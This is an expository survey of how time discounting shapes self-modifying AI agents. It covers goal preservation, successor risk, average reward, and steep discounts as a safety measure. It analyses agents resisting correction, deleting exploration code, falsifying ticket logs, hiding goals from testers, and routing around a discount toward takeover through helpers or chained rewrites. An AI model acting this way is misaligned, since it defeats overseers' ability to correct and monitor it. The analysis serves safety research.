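The result by Hibbard that an agent with a constant γ will change neither γ nor its utility function depends on how the agent compares policies. In his model, a policy π takes the history h and returns an action a′ and the policy π′ to use next. Its value is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ·v(π′, ha′)

where u(h) is the utility of the history so far, ha′ is that history followed by the action, and the last term averages over what the agent might observe next. The optimal policy, π*, always returns the action and next policy with the highest value.

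π* cannot gain by handing over to another policy. For a handover to help, the other policy would have to be worth more than π* after at least one possible observation. Both values include the same current utility and multiply the future by the same γ, so the other policy would have to choose a more valuable action and successor than π* would. It cannot, because π* already chooses the most valuable ones available.

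The present agent uses its own γ to value a successor's work, even if the successor would use a different γ. Suppose the repair agent has γ = 0.99 per minute and can double its speed by stopping work for 10 minutes, which raises the value of its work from 100 to 181. A successor with γ = 0.9 would reject that rewrite, so its work would be worth only 100 to the present agent. A successor with γ = 0.999 would accept it, but would also accept a doubling that took two hours, which would make its work worth only 60 to the present agent. The present agent therefore has no reason to install either successor.

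Hibbard uses a constant γ to keep the recursion simple. The argument should also work for any discount that meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition, because the agent then always ranks policies as it did at the start.

Hibbard explains that the agent can still improve its predictions. It can't judge a better predictive model by looking ahead with the old one, so it has to judge the model against its past observations. His framework already includes this kind of learning.

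The proof assumes that the environment can't read the agent's program. If others can read it, the agent may gain by changing its goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an AI might do this to bargain, make credible promises or resist blackmail. A repair agent negotiating a fee might make itself visibly more patient so that customers couldn't expect it to give in first.

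### Three ways to judge a rewrite

Hibbard proves that the agent has an optimal policy that does not change its program. Policies that change it might be equally good, so he adds a rule that the agent changes its program only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues drop this rule and define three kinds of agent, which differ in the utility function they use to evaluate the future and the policy they expect to be following then.

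| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to act later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Present or future | Seeks an easily satisfied utility function |
| Ignorant | The present one | Present | Is indifferent to rewrites and may damage itself |
| Realistic | The present one | The one the rewrite installs | Makes only rewrites that cost it nothing by its present standard |

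Suppose the repair agent closes a ticket every other minute, for a utility of 1 in those minutes and 0 in the rest. With γ = 0.99, its discounted utility totals about 50. A hedonistic agent could raise this total to 100, the highest possible value, by replacing its utility function with the constant 1. Everitt and colleagues prove that this change is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. In the worst case, the agent then tries only to survive and is hard to stop.

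An ignorant agent expects to keep acting as it does now, however it changes its program. It therefore assigns the same value to a rewrite that would stop it closing tickets, a rewrite that would make it better at its job, and no rewrite at all.

A realistic agent foresees that if it gave itself a constant utility function, it would have no reason to close tickets, and it judges this loss by its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also choose the actions that are best by its first utility function, even if it breaks ties arbitrarily. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster with essentially the same behaviour.

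The guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches, so a later policy may perform poorly in others. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent changing the information its utility function receives. If the repair agent's utility function counts closed tickets in a log, the agent may keep that function and falsify the log.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem gives the agent more freedom than any real system has, because it can make any rewrite at any time. The result therefore also covers agents with fewer options. Its other assumptions are harder to meet:

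- The first policy is exactly optimal. Tětek and colleagues find that with imperfect optimisation, misalignment can grow exponentially through self-modification.
- The agent's utility function and its beliefs about the world are indifferent to modification as such. The utility function scores what happens in the world, with no penalty or bonus for rewriting. This spares the designer from having to write rules that allow useful rewrites and forbid harmful ones.
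- The agent knows what each rewrite will do to its later behaviour. Everitt and colleagues name relaxing this assumption as an important next step.
- The discount factor is fixed, and utility per step stays between 0 and 1.

An agent that keeps its goals when it rewrites itself also keeps any mistakes the designer made in them. Suppose the designer gave the repair agent γ = 0.999 and now wants to lower it to 0.99. The agent expects a chance to spend two hours doubling its speed, which by its present discount would raise the value of its work from 1,000 to 1,774. With γ = 0.99 it would turn that chance down. By its present discount, the correction would lower the value of its work by 774, so it has a reason to resist.

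Everitt and colleagues describe related problems with learning. If designers want an agent's utility function to change as it learns about people's values, a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also remove code that makes it explore. For example, if the designer has the repair agent try an unfamiliar method on one ticket in a hundred, the agent may delete that instruction because it expects unfamiliar methods to do worse.

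### When the agent cannot be sure of its successor

Everitt's realistic agent knows how its next policy will behave when it chooses that policy, but an agent that trains a more capable successor usually can't know how the successor will behave. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that many AIs would therefore decline to improve themselves, for the same reasons that people worry about building AI more capable than humans.

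Copying the objective into a separate successor may not help. If the objective gives each AI credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the successor becomes a stronger competitor for the same metal. Exact copies of the original may compete for the same reason.

The original AI could make both programs depend on a single objective, or retrain itself instead of building a successor. Salib argues that the successor could still learn a different goal in training. He describes an AI rewarded in training for opening chests with keys. Keys were always scarcer than chests there, and when researchers later put the AI in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys, though half were useless. Similarly, an AI trained to make paper clips might come to value bending metal, while its successor might find casting more efficient and come to value that. The first AI would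 then count its successor as a failure, even though the successor made more paper clips.

Salib gives three reasons to expect this to happen often. Many different goals earn reward in the same training environment, concrete goals are easier to plan around than abstract ones, and developers discard systems that openly pursue the reward signal. The original also can't simply copy its learned goals, because they are spread across billions of parameters in a form that nobody can yet read. An agent might likewise learn a time preference different from the γ its designer chose for training, and the theorems would then give it a reason to keep the learned one.

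Of the three agents above, only the realistic one has a reason to worry about this. A hedonistic agent would accept a successor that satisfied the successor's own goals, and an ignorant agent wouldn't foresee the change.

Salib thinks AIs will probably learn to recognise this danger before they can improve themselves, and learn to improve themselves before they can control the result. He reasons that recognising the danger requires an understanding of goals, while self-improvement requires both that understanding and skill in machine learning research. Control is harder still because an aligned successor is only one of many capable successors an AI might build. He predicts that progress would pause at roughly human-level ability, at least if the decision were left to the AIs.

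Critics reply that an agent could start with safer changes, such as better processors, separate narrow tools, or temporary copies that it deletes after each task. It could also test small changes and restore a backup if its goals drifted. Salib answers that safer changes are less likely to transform an AI's capabilities, and that a successor with new goals wouldn't want anyone to restore the old ones. Backups therefore help only if the successor can't interfere with them. He accepts that faster hardware is relatively low-risk, but thinks a large enough speedup could still change an AI's priorities.

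The one-rewrite rule, (1−p)·k·e^(−ρT) > 1, helps to weigh these arguments. Let p be the chance that the successor doesn't share the agent's goals, and suppose such a successor is worth nothing to the agent. An agent that recognises this risk may still rewrite itself. For example, it would turn down an instant thousandfold gain only if p were at least 99.9%. Salib doesn't estimate p, so his argument doesn't establish that p would be high enough to make the agent decline.

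Repeated rewrites can lead the agent to accept a very high total risk. Suppose each of ten instant rewrites doubles its reward rate and has a 30% chance of producing a successor with different goals. Each rewrite passes the test, because 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, which is greater than 1. After all ten, the probability that the agent's goals have survived is only 2.8%, but the expected value of its work is 29 times what it was.

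A hostile successor might have negative value, but accounting for this barely lowers the acceptable risk when the gain is large. With the earlier penalty of ten times the value of present work, the acceptable risk falls to 8% for a doubling but is still 98.9% for a thousandfold gain.

Salib's argument is much stronger if the reward has a cap. An agent that already earns 90% of the maximum can increase its reward by at most 11%, so it should decline any rewrite with more than a 10% chance of changing its goals.

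The agent may also be able to reduce p by testing the successor first. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, similarly proposes that designers estimate and minimise the probability of failure, because ethical properties are hard to prove. Suppose the repair agent with γ = 0.99 could double its speed at once with a p of 60%. The rewrite would be worth 80, compared with 100 for leaving the code alone. If half an hour of tests led to changes that cut p to 20%, the rewrite would be worth 118 and the agent would make it. If the same tests took two hours, the rewrite would be worth only 48. A more patient agent could accept the longer tests, while a very impatient one would also care less about a successor whose goals diverged later.

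## Getting good long-run performance from a discounted objective

Some designers discount only for convenience. The company that runs the repair agent may care as much about tickets closed next year as those closed today, and have set γ = 0.99 per minute because its learning algorithm needed a discount. Dewanto and Gallagher call this artificial discounting and give several reasons for it. Many algorithms start from a guess at the value of each situation and correct it in rounds. With a discount, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so cutting the error to a hundredth takes up to about 460 rounds with γ = 0.99 and 4,600 with γ = 0.999. Without a discount, the basic method may never converge. Discounting also makes estimates less noisy, because chance events far in the future count for little.

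The agent then has a different objective from the company's, and may perform badly in the long run even if it pursues its own objective perfectly.

### Giving up on a better method

A bandit problem is a simple model of exploration, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options whose payoffs it doesn't fully know. Suppose the repair agent handles one ticket a minute with a method that fixes 90% of them. A new method fixes either every ticket or none, and a single test would show which. By simple arithmetic, the test is worthwhile if the chance that the new method works is greater than

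s(1−γ)/(1−γs)

where s is the old method's success rate. This threshold is 47% with γ = 0.9, 8.3% with γ = 0.99 and 0.9% with γ = 0.999.

If the new method has a 5% chance of working, an agent with γ = 0.99 never runs the test. If the method would have worked, the agent loses a tenth of a ticket every minute from then on, or more than 52,000 tickets in a year. Running the test would have lost it at most 0.9 of a ticket. The agent's regret, its shortfall against the best available method, grows in proportion to time.

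An agent that does run tests can still give up too early. Suppose the new method fixes 95% of tickets if it is good and 50% if it is bad, and the agent considers the two equally likely. If the first two attempts fail, the chance that the method is good drops to about 1%. The agent would then expect one more test to result in about 0.4 fewer fixed tickets, while even knowing for certain whether the method is good would gain it only 0.05 of a ticket. It goes back to its old method, which gives it no further evidence about the new one, so it never tries the new one again.

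A good method fails on its first two tickets one time in 400. With γ = 0.999, the agent gives up after three failures in a row, which happens to a good method one time in 8,000. A higher γ makes this mistake rarer, but for any fixed γ below 1, a long enough run of bad luck makes the agent stop testing permanently. The average regret therefore still grows in proportion to time, though more slowly.

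The designer can prevent this by making the agent keep testing the new method, but less and less often. If it tests the method on the nth ticket with probability 1/n, it runs about 14 tests in its first million tickets. Even if the method is bad, the agent loses fewer than six tickets to these tests. Since the number of tests grows without limit, early bad luck can't permanently decide whether the agent uses the method.

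### When an agent can learn to act optimally

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, ask whether one agent could learn to do well in every environment that a computer program can generate. They consider only environments without randomness, and they use two standards. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the value of its policy approaches the best possible value as time goes on. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if this holds on average over time, which lets it make serious mistakes forever as long as they take up a vanishing share of its life. They prove three results:

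- Under any discount that a computer can calculate, no agent is strongly optimal.
- With a constant γ, a weakly optimal agent exists, but no deterministic program can implement one.
- If reward at step n has weight 1/(n(n+1)), no agent is even weakly optimal.

The proof of the first result also applies to the repair agent. Suppose its usual work earns half a unit of reward a minute, and work on a new platform earns nothing. If the platform never leads to any reward, a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop spending long stretches on it. A second world could look the same to this agent even though 29 uninterrupted minutes on the platform would raise its reward rate to 1 for good, and the agent would never find out. With γ = 0.99, those 29 minutes carry about a quarter of the discount weight, so the platform would be worth about three quarters of the maximum, while the agent's usual work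 is worth half.

An agent therefore has to keep exploring forever, and the weak standard allows this. Lattimore and Hutter's agent starts exploring at step n with probability 1/n, and then acts at random for log n steps. The rest of the time, it finds the first environment on a fixed list that fits everything it has seen, and follows the best policy for that environment. The bursts grow without limit, so they eventually exceed any fixed horizon.

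This takes far too long to be useful. With natural logarithms, a burst reaches 29 steps only after about 4 trillion steps, or over seven million years at one step per minute. Even then, random choices between two actions would pick the platform 29 times in a row in only about one in 500 million bursts.

The discount in the third result, like Hutter's 1/t², is time-consistent and has a horizon that grows with the agent's age, so a year-old agent cares about improvements that take a year. To rule out such improvements, the agent would repeatedly have to explore for as long as it had already lived. Each period of exploration would make up half its life by the time it ended, so its average performance could not approach the best possible.

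That doesn't make a constant γ better for the company. Both standards measure performance by the agent's own discount, so they are harder to meet for an agent with a growing horizon. An agent with γ = 0.99 could be weakly optimal and still turn down every chance to double its speed by stopping for two hours.

Neither standard penalises mistakes that the agent can't undo. If the repair agent destroyed the ticket database during an experiment, it would count as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better. Lattimore and Hutter think this problem is unavoidable for learning agents in environments where such mistakes are possible. This is a serious limitation for an agent that experiments on its own code.

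Lattimore and Hutter also report Orseau's proof that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, eventually stops exploring in some of them. They expect that AIXI would become weakly optimal if a designer added bursts of exploration.

### Raising γ

If the company cares about the long run, it could choose a γ closer to 1. How close depends on the slowest investment the agent should make. By the rule for a single rewrite, the agent will stop for T minutes to double its speed only if γ is above 2^(−1/T). This threshold is 0.933 for a ten-minute rewrite, 0.9942 for a two-hour one and 0.9999987 for a year-long one.

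*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example in which discounting keeps an agent from ever reaching its goal. The agent can reach the goal in five steps with costs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, then incur no further cost, or it can incur a cost of 1 per step forever. Solving the example's inequality shows that an agent with a discount factor below about 0.916 never goes to the goal. A repair agent with a daily discount factor below that threshold might patch the same fault every day instead of completing a permanent fix that takes five days and has a higher cost each day.

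A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every γ from some threshold up to 1. Such a policy also maximises average reward. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, point out that a different policy may tie with it at a γ above this threshold, so finding the threshold for one policy isn't enough. They define the Blackwell discount factor as the level above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal, and prove that it exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions.

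A designer can't find this level by trying a few values of γ and checking whether the agent's choice has settled. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that the best choice can switch back and forth any number of times as γ rises. In one of their examples, one action earns 1 immediately, while another earns 6 after one step and then loses 8 a step later. The second action is worth 6γ − 8γ², which is less than 1 at γ = 0.2, more than 1 at γ = 0.4 and less than 1 again at γ = 0.6.

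They also give a formula for a γ that is always high enough:

γ = 1 − 1/(2·N^(N/2+2)·(L+1)^N)

Here N = 2S − 1 and L = 2S·r·m^(2S)·4^S, where S is the number of states. All probabilities and rewards are fractions with denominator m, and no reward is larger than r/m. With two states, and rewards and probabilities in tenths between 0 and 1, γ has to be within about 4 × 10⁻²³ of 1. With ten states, it has to be within about 10⁻⁵⁵³. In standard floating-point arithmetic, both values of γ round to 1.

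The formula covers the worst case for each problem size, so a typical problem probably needs a much lower γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik also expect that tighter limits are possible. But no single γ is safe for every problem. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites a result by Schwartz that discounting can miss the best policy even when γ is arbitrarily close to 1.

Dewanto and Gallagher explain that a γ extremely close to 1 also causes trouble, because rounding errors can hide the differences between policies that have the same average reward but earn different amounts along the way. They recommend a γ above the threshold but not too close to 1, although the threshold is hard to find.

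An agent that can always improve itself further may have no such threshold, because the proof requires a finite number of states. In Hutter's example of an agent that waits for a single reward, the best cycle to act in gets later as γ rises, so no policy is best for every γ close to 1. Similarly, a self-improving agent might spend longer and longer on its code as γ rises, and never settle on one plan.

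### Using average reward instead

A designer can avoid choosing γ by having the agent maximise average reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* compares this objective with discounted reward in a choice between three actions. With γ = 0.9, the actions are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so a discounting agent takes the second. An average-reward agent takes the third, which leads to the highest average reward, 11 per step. The discounted values are consistent with the second action earning 10 per step after a delay of five steps, and the third earning 11 per step after a delay of six. If so, the discounting agent would also choose the third action once γ exceeded 10/11.

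Average reward makes the agent accept any finite delay for a lasting gain. It also fails to rank policies if the run is certain to end. Dewanto and Gallagher note that if the agent earns nothing after it stops, every policy has a long-run average of zero. A repair agent with a constant 1% chance of being switched off each minute would therefore have no reason to close any tickets.

When policies have the same average reward, a designer can break the tie by comparing their bias, which is the total by which the agent's rewards exceed or fall short of that average. Further tie-breaks of this kind eventually lead to a Blackwell-optimal policy. For a run that is certain to end, ranking by bias amounts to ranking by total reward.

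Average reward can also change abruptly when a policy changes only slightly. Suppose the agent earns 1 a day and has a daily chance p of installing a rewrite that leaves it earning nothing from then on. Its average reward is 1 if p is zero, but 0 if p is even one in a billion. With a daily discount factor of γ = 0.99, a p of one in a million lowers its expected discounted reward only from 100 to 99.99. Grand-Clément and Petrik warn that such jumps in average reward can make it inefficient to improve a policy by small adjustments.

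They also report that nearly all recent algorithms for average reward make strong assumptions about how the agent moves between states, such as that it can return to a state it has left. An irreversible rewrite could violate these assumptions. The theory of discounted reward doesn't require them.

### The case against discounting in endless tasks

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that designers should stop using discounted reward as the objective in continuing tasks, where a run never divides into separate episodes. Their argument concerns agents that face too many situations to store a separate choice for each. These agents use function approximation, in which a compact program, such as a neural network, handles every situation but can't represent every possible policy.

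If an agent can store a separate choice for each situation, some policy is best in every situation at once. A compact program usually can't represent that policy. One version of the repair agent might do better than another when it starts with a hardware fault but worse when it starts with a software fault. Their discounted values determine which version is better overall only if the designer decides how much each situation counts.

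The designer could count only the situation in which the agent starts. Naik and colleagues object that this overweights the early part of the agent's life, and that the agent may never return to its starting situation. With γ = 0.99 per minute, 95% of the weight falls within the first five hours.

The designer could instead weight each situation by the share of time the agent spends in it, but then γ no longer affects how policies rank. Suppose an agent earns 1 and 0 in alternate minutes. With γ = 0.9, its discounted value is 5.26 at the start of a rewarded minute and 4.74 at the start of an unrewarded one, which average to 5. Multiplying by 1 − γ gives 0.5, the agent's average reward. With γ = 0.5, the values are 1.33 and 0.67, and the same calculation gives 0.5. Naik and colleagues show that the result equals the average reward for any γ below 1, so the designer would be maximising average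 reward.

Common algorithms don't do this. Q-learning, for instance, picks the action with the highest discounted value in each situation, so its choices do depend on γ. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after five steps. With a low γ, the agent takes the smaller reward every time. Raising γ fixes this only above a threshold that depends on the environment, which is unknown. They add that most algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1, and therefore recommend maximising average reward directly.

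A designer might reply that the starting situation is a reasonable basis for comparison. If the company launches its agent once, on a known date, each version of the program can be given a single score, its discounted value from that date. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) confirms that the discounted objective, unlike average reward, depends on where the agent starts.

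Another reply is that discounting may still help as part of the method even if it doesn't define the goal. Dewanto and Gallagher give reasons of this kind for artificial discounting, and Naik and colleagues themselves allow that an algorithm could use γ as a tuning parameter while maximising average reward. Their argument works best against a designer who wants lasting performance but treats γ as a harmless technical setting, and is weaker against someone who actually prefers earlier reward.

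### When a shorter horizon works better

A long horizon is useful only if the agent can predict far enough ahead. Suppose the agent's probability for what happens next may be off by 0.01 at each step. A result of Tětek and colleagues implies that its probability for events over the next t steps may then be off by 1 − 0.99^t, which is about 0.10 after ten steps and 0.63 after a hundred. An agent with γ = 0.9 puts most of its discount weight on steps it can still predict fairly well, but one with γ = 0.999 relies heavily on predictions that may be worthless.

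Jiang and co-authors argued in 2015 that with a poor model or little data, an agent can do better by planning with a shorter horizon than the one its designer cares about. For example, suppose the company's own γ is 0.999 per minute, and the repair agent considers 100 rewrites that each take an hour. None would change the agent's speed, but its estimates of their effect have a typical error of 10 percentage points. With γ = 0.999, the agent accepts any rewrite that appears to raise its speed by more than 6.2%, so it installs about 27 of them and wastes about 27 hours. With γ = 0.99, it would require an apparent gain of more than 83% and would almost certainly install none.

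By the company's own standard, the agent with the "wrong" discount does better here. But it would reject a real 50% speed-up that took an hour, even though this would raise the value of its work from 1,000 to 1,413 at γ = 0.999. An agent that allowed for errors in its estimates could avoid both mistakes. If most rewrites of this kind are useless, it should assume that an apparent gain of 10% is mostly noise. A shorter horizon gives some of the same protection, but more crudely.

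### How small errors can grow through self-modification

Tětek and colleagues work out how much an agent can lose when it lacks the perfect rationality that Everitt's theorem assumes. They consider four kinds of imperfection and measure each by the discounted value the agent loses compared with the best it could achieve from its present situation. If utility per step is between 0 and 1, this loss is at most 1/(1−γ).

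In the table, ε is the size of the agent's error, γ is the discount factor it uses and γ* is the correct one. The first three examples use ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, and the last uses γ = 0.98 and γ* = 0.99. Losses are out of 100.

| Imperfection | Limit on the loss at step t | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes chooses slightly worse actions | ε/γ^(t−1), up to 1/(1−γ) | 0.01 at first, 100 after about 917 steps |
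| Has a slightly wrong utility function | 2ε/(1−γ) | 2 |
| Has slightly wrong beliefs about what happens next | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | 99.5 |
| Is too impatient | about (2γ*^h − 1)/(1−γ*), where h is the half-life of γ in steps | 42 |

Only the first limit grows with time. Errors of knowledge can do a lot of harm from the start, as the third row shows, but self-modification doesn't make them worse. By Everitt's theorem, an agent that optimises perfectly adopts a later program only if it is as good as the first by the agent's own standard.

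The limit for impatience comes from a choice between two streams of reward. One pays 1 per step until the half-life of the agent's discount and nothing afterwards, and the other pays nothing until then and 1 per step from then on. The impatient agent values them equally, because half of its discount weight lies on each side of the half-life, so it may take the first. (The short formula in the paper lacks a minus sign in the exponent, which the version in the table restores.)

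Suppose the company's γ* is 0.99 per minute but its agent uses 0.9, which has a half-life of about 6.6 minutes. The agent may then choose to work for less than seven minutes and never again, rather than wait seven minutes and then work forever. That choice loses about 87 out of a possible 100 by the company's standard. An agent with γ = 0.99 that works for a company with γ* = 0.999 can also lose up to about 87% of the maximum.

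Errors in optimisation can grow over time because discounting gives late losses little weight. Suppose the agent's first program comes within ε of the best possible value. If a later program loses δ at step t, the starting value falls by γ^(t−1)·δ. This drop can't exceed ε, so δ is at most ε/γ^(t−1). With ε = 0.01, this limit reaches the maximum possible loss after about 66 steps at γ = 0.9 and about 917 at γ = 0.99.

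Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit. It runs a series of programs, each of which installs the next. The programs work normally up to a certain step and do nothing after it. With γ = 0.99 per minute, the repair agent could close a ticket every minute for about 15 hours and then stop forever. This would reduce its discounted total, measured from the start, by only about a hundredth of a ticket. An agent that can't rewrite itself is safer in their model, because the same program makes every later decision and loses at most ε at each one.

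Raising γ delays the collapse more than making the agent more accurate does. With γ = 0.99, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.000001 only doubles the time to total loss, from about 917 steps to about 1,834. Keeping ε at 0.01 and raising γ to 0.999 increases it to about 11,500 steps.

The limit applies to the average loss, so an unlucky agent may fail much sooner. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the agent could install a program that stops working forever if an event with a probability of one in 10,000 occurs on the first step, and the average loss would still be within ε.

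Tětek and colleagues also add up the four limits for an agent with all four imperfections, and note that changing the agent's discount can sometimes improve the combined guarantee. For example, a smaller γ reduces the possible harm from wrong beliefs but makes the agent more impatient. The limits for knowledge and optimisation use the agent's discount, while the limit for impatience uses the correct one, so the sum is easiest to interpret when the two discounts are close.

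These are all worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues say their results don't mean every such agent will perform this badly. For wrong beliefs, they show that random errors can cause losses within a constant factor of the worst case, but they give no such result for errors in optimisation. The agent in their construction fails because its programs are bad at exactly the point where discounting makes the losses count for little. Ordinary mistakes might be spread more evenly, and some would be harmless. The argument still shows that a good discounted score at the start doesn't guarantee good performance later.

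The model also assumes that nobody corrects the agent. A company could limit the damage by regularly restoring the original program. If γ = 0.99 and the program is within 0.01 of the best at each restart, restoring it every 100 minutes would keep the upper bound on the average loss at or below 0.027 of a ticket. But this would also remove any real improvements the agent had made.

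## Limiting ambition with a steep discount, and how that fails

An agent that cares too little about the future can serve its company badly, but some people see its impatience as a safety feature. Gaining power over people takes time, and so does hiding a bad goal until nobody can interfere. An agent that hardly values next week has little reason to start either, or to spend long improving its own code. With an exponential discount, it also has no reason to make itself more patient. The discount shrinks the value of every slow plan, so the designer doesn't have to recognise the dangerous ones in advance.

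An informal online proposal gives a numerical example in which a paperclip maximiser could start a takeover of the world with a ten-minute phone call, but would have to wait half a year for the result. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁷ grams. At roughly a gram per paperclip, with a couple of orders of magnitude added for the benefit of working undisturbed, the takeover would yield about 10³⁰ paperclips, which is close to 2¹⁰⁰. Each half-life of delay halves their present value, so after 100 half-lives they are worth slightly less than one paperclip now. The AI should therefore ignore any takeover that takes longer than 100 half-lives.

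This is the rule for a single rewrite with k = 10³⁰, which allows a delay of log₂ k, or about 100, half-lives. The limit is about 100 seconds for a half-life of one second, and just under five days for the repair agent's half-life of 69 minutes.

The estimate changes little even if the size of the prize is badly wrong, because the justified wait grows only with the logarithm of the prize. A prize of 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, would justify waiting only 266 half-lives. But the logarithm is also a problem for the designer, who needs the agent to value some slow work. If the company wants the agent to prefer a week-long job worth 1,000 tickets to a single ticket now, the half-life must be at least 17 hours, since a prize of 1,000 justifies a wait of ten half-lives. A hundred half-lives would then last at least ten weeks.

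### Test systems and question-answering systems

A related proposal would use impatience to expose bad goals during testing. Suppose testers give a paperclip AI the chance to steal some resources and make 10 extra paperclips. A patient AI might refuse because the testers would switch it off for stealing, whereas good behaviour would earn their trust and let it turn the Earth into paperclips a week later. Its refusal would therefore be no evidence that it was safe.

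Under the proposal, paperclips lose about 35% of their weight with each hour of delay. The 6 × 10²⁷ paperclips that could be made from the Earth are then worth about 0.0002 of a paperclip if they arrive in a week, so the AI takes the 10 paperclips and reveals its goal. But an AI that could finish its takeover within six days would still do better to wait. For a takeover that fast, the proposed remedy is a steeper discount or a utility function that flattens out as paperclips accumulate. If utility were the square root of the number of paperclips, the six-day threshold would fall to three days.

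The company would presumably want a more patient version for real work. The proposal is to lengthen the half-life gradually as confidence grows, but each increase gives the AI reasons to act that earlier tests could not have revealed. A passed test is also weak evidence if the patient version comes from a new training run, because that run may produce different goals.

*Can time preferences make AI safe?* gives a system that only answers questions a fixed deadline, after which its utility stays at zero. A deception takes time to devise and longer to benefit the system. If the deadline falls between those two points, the system can devise the deception but gain nothing from it. It might describe the scheme to its operators if a truthful answer earned utility now, which would help them monitor other AIs.

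A fixed deadline is time-consistent, but it gives the system no reason to answer anything after it passes. An operator who keeps extending the deadline creates the moving horizon that Lattimore and Hutter showed to be time-inconsistent. If the system expects extensions and values the reward it would get during them, long deceptions become worthwhile again.

### Cheap plans and short steps

The limit of 100 half-lives assumes that the AI gives up about one paperclip now to attempt a takeover. More generally, the longest worthwhile delay is log₂(prize / reward given up now) half-lives. If the repair agent spends one second starting the plan, it gives up a sixtieth of a ticket, and the limit rises to about 106 half-lives. If it spends a microsecond, the limit is about 126. If it gives up nothing, there is no limit, since even a tiny expected gain is better than none.

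One defence of a steep discount is that real plans nearly always use some time or computing power. This is reasonable for an agent whose processors are all busy, but not for one with spare servers. Rounding might also help. Standard double-precision arithmetic has no positive number smaller than about 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴, so a program that stores discount weights in this form gives zero weight to any reward more than about 1,075 half-lives away. The agent would then be indifferent to a takeover that didn't reduce its earlier rewards, but it would still have no reason to avoid one.

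An agent can also carry out a long plan without ever valuing its final result. Suppose each of a series of rewrites uses up 10% of the repair agent's output for just under one half-life and makes it 10% faster permanently. Each rewrite is worthwhile by itself, because the extra output comes soon enough to outweigh the output lost. After 725 rewrites, which take about five weeks, the agent is 10³⁰ times as fast. It would have rejected a five-week plan that gave no reward until the end, even if that reward were 10³⁰.

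This doesn't work if the agent earns no reward during the steps, because the steps' limits then add up to the limit for a single plan. As with repeated self-improvement, the discount is least effective when the agent keeps earning reward while it grows.

Impatience also makes the agent careless about delayed harm. Suppose a shortcut saves the repair agent one minute but causes a permanent outage a day later. With γ = 0.99 per minute, all the tickets it would lose are worth about 0.00005 of a ticket now, while the minute saved is worth one full ticket, so the agent takes the shortcut. An AI with a discount half-life of one second would accept the destruction of the world tomorrow for almost any gain today, even if it did not seek power.

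### Successors without the discount

Hibbard proved that an agent keeps its discount factor γ, but the proof is about the program that will choose the agent's own later actions. An impatient agent may also build separate programs, and it cares about what they do only while the discount leaves that some weight.

Suppose the repair agent builds a helper that works exactly as the agent would for a day and then pursues plans that last for years. If reward can't exceed 1 a minute, everything the helper does after the first day can change the agent's discounted value by at most 0.00005 of a ticket, which the agent earns in about three milliseconds. If giving the helper the same discount takes longer than that, the agent should leave the discount out.

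The agent does have a reason to reject a helper whose patience would show early, such as one that would stop work for two hours to double its speed. The discount therefore protects best against successors that waste the next few hours, and hardly at all against those that become dangerous next month. A designer could forbid the agent to create other programs, or require each one to use the same discount, but the protection would then depend on that rule rather than on the agent's impatience.

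### Influence on the past

Exponential weights grow as quickly into the past as they shrink into the future. In *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*, Armstrong shows how this could distract an agent that assigns even a small probability to time travel. Suppose the agent discounts by 10% a year from its launch and puts the chance of influencing the past at 0.1%. After 70 years, current rewards have a weight of about 0.06%, while rewards at launch still have a weight of 1. A 0.1% chance of adding a unit of reward at launch is then worth more than a certain unit today, so the agent should spend its time trying to influence the past.

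The agent is being consistent, because at launch it already wanted its later self to search. Success would increase the rewards it valued most. A steeper discount makes the problem arise sooner. With a one-second half-life, after 100 seconds the agent values one unit of reward at launch as much as about 10³⁰ units of current reward. If the formula also covers times before launch, the agent has a reason to search from the start.

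Some commenters reply that 0.1% is far too high, perhaps by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Armstrong answers that exponential shrinkage eventually overcomes any such factor. Shrinking by a hundred orders of magnitude takes about 2,200 years at a discount rate of 10% a year, but only five and a half minutes with a one-second half-life. A stronger reply is that the agent's decision should depend on how much an hour of research raises its chance of reaching the past, not on whether time travel is possible. If research can't raise that chance, even an enormous reward gives the agent no reason to do it.

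Armstrong corrects this by resetting the agent's past utility to zero or a small value at regular intervals. This changes the agent's objective, so an agent that foresaw the change might resist it. He therefore proposes compensating the agent in utility for whatever it loses by the change. An objective that sums only rewards from the current moment onward, like Schmidhuber's, already excludes past utility.

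Armstrong notes that the agent could still create subagents that research time travel and return to the present with extra resources, raising its current utility before the next cut-off. Capping utility at any one time would make this less attractive. It would also help with other remote possibilities, such as a tiny chance of an unimaginably large number of paperclips within the hour, which no discount on delay can offset.

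### More thinking in the same 100 seconds

With a half-life of one second, a takeover has to succeed within about 100 seconds of outside time. In that time, an agent that has become a thousand times faster can do as much thinking as it once did in about 28 hours, and one that has become a million times faster can do about three years' worth. The designer's formula is unchanged, but the agent can now think through plans that were out of reach when the designer chose the formula.

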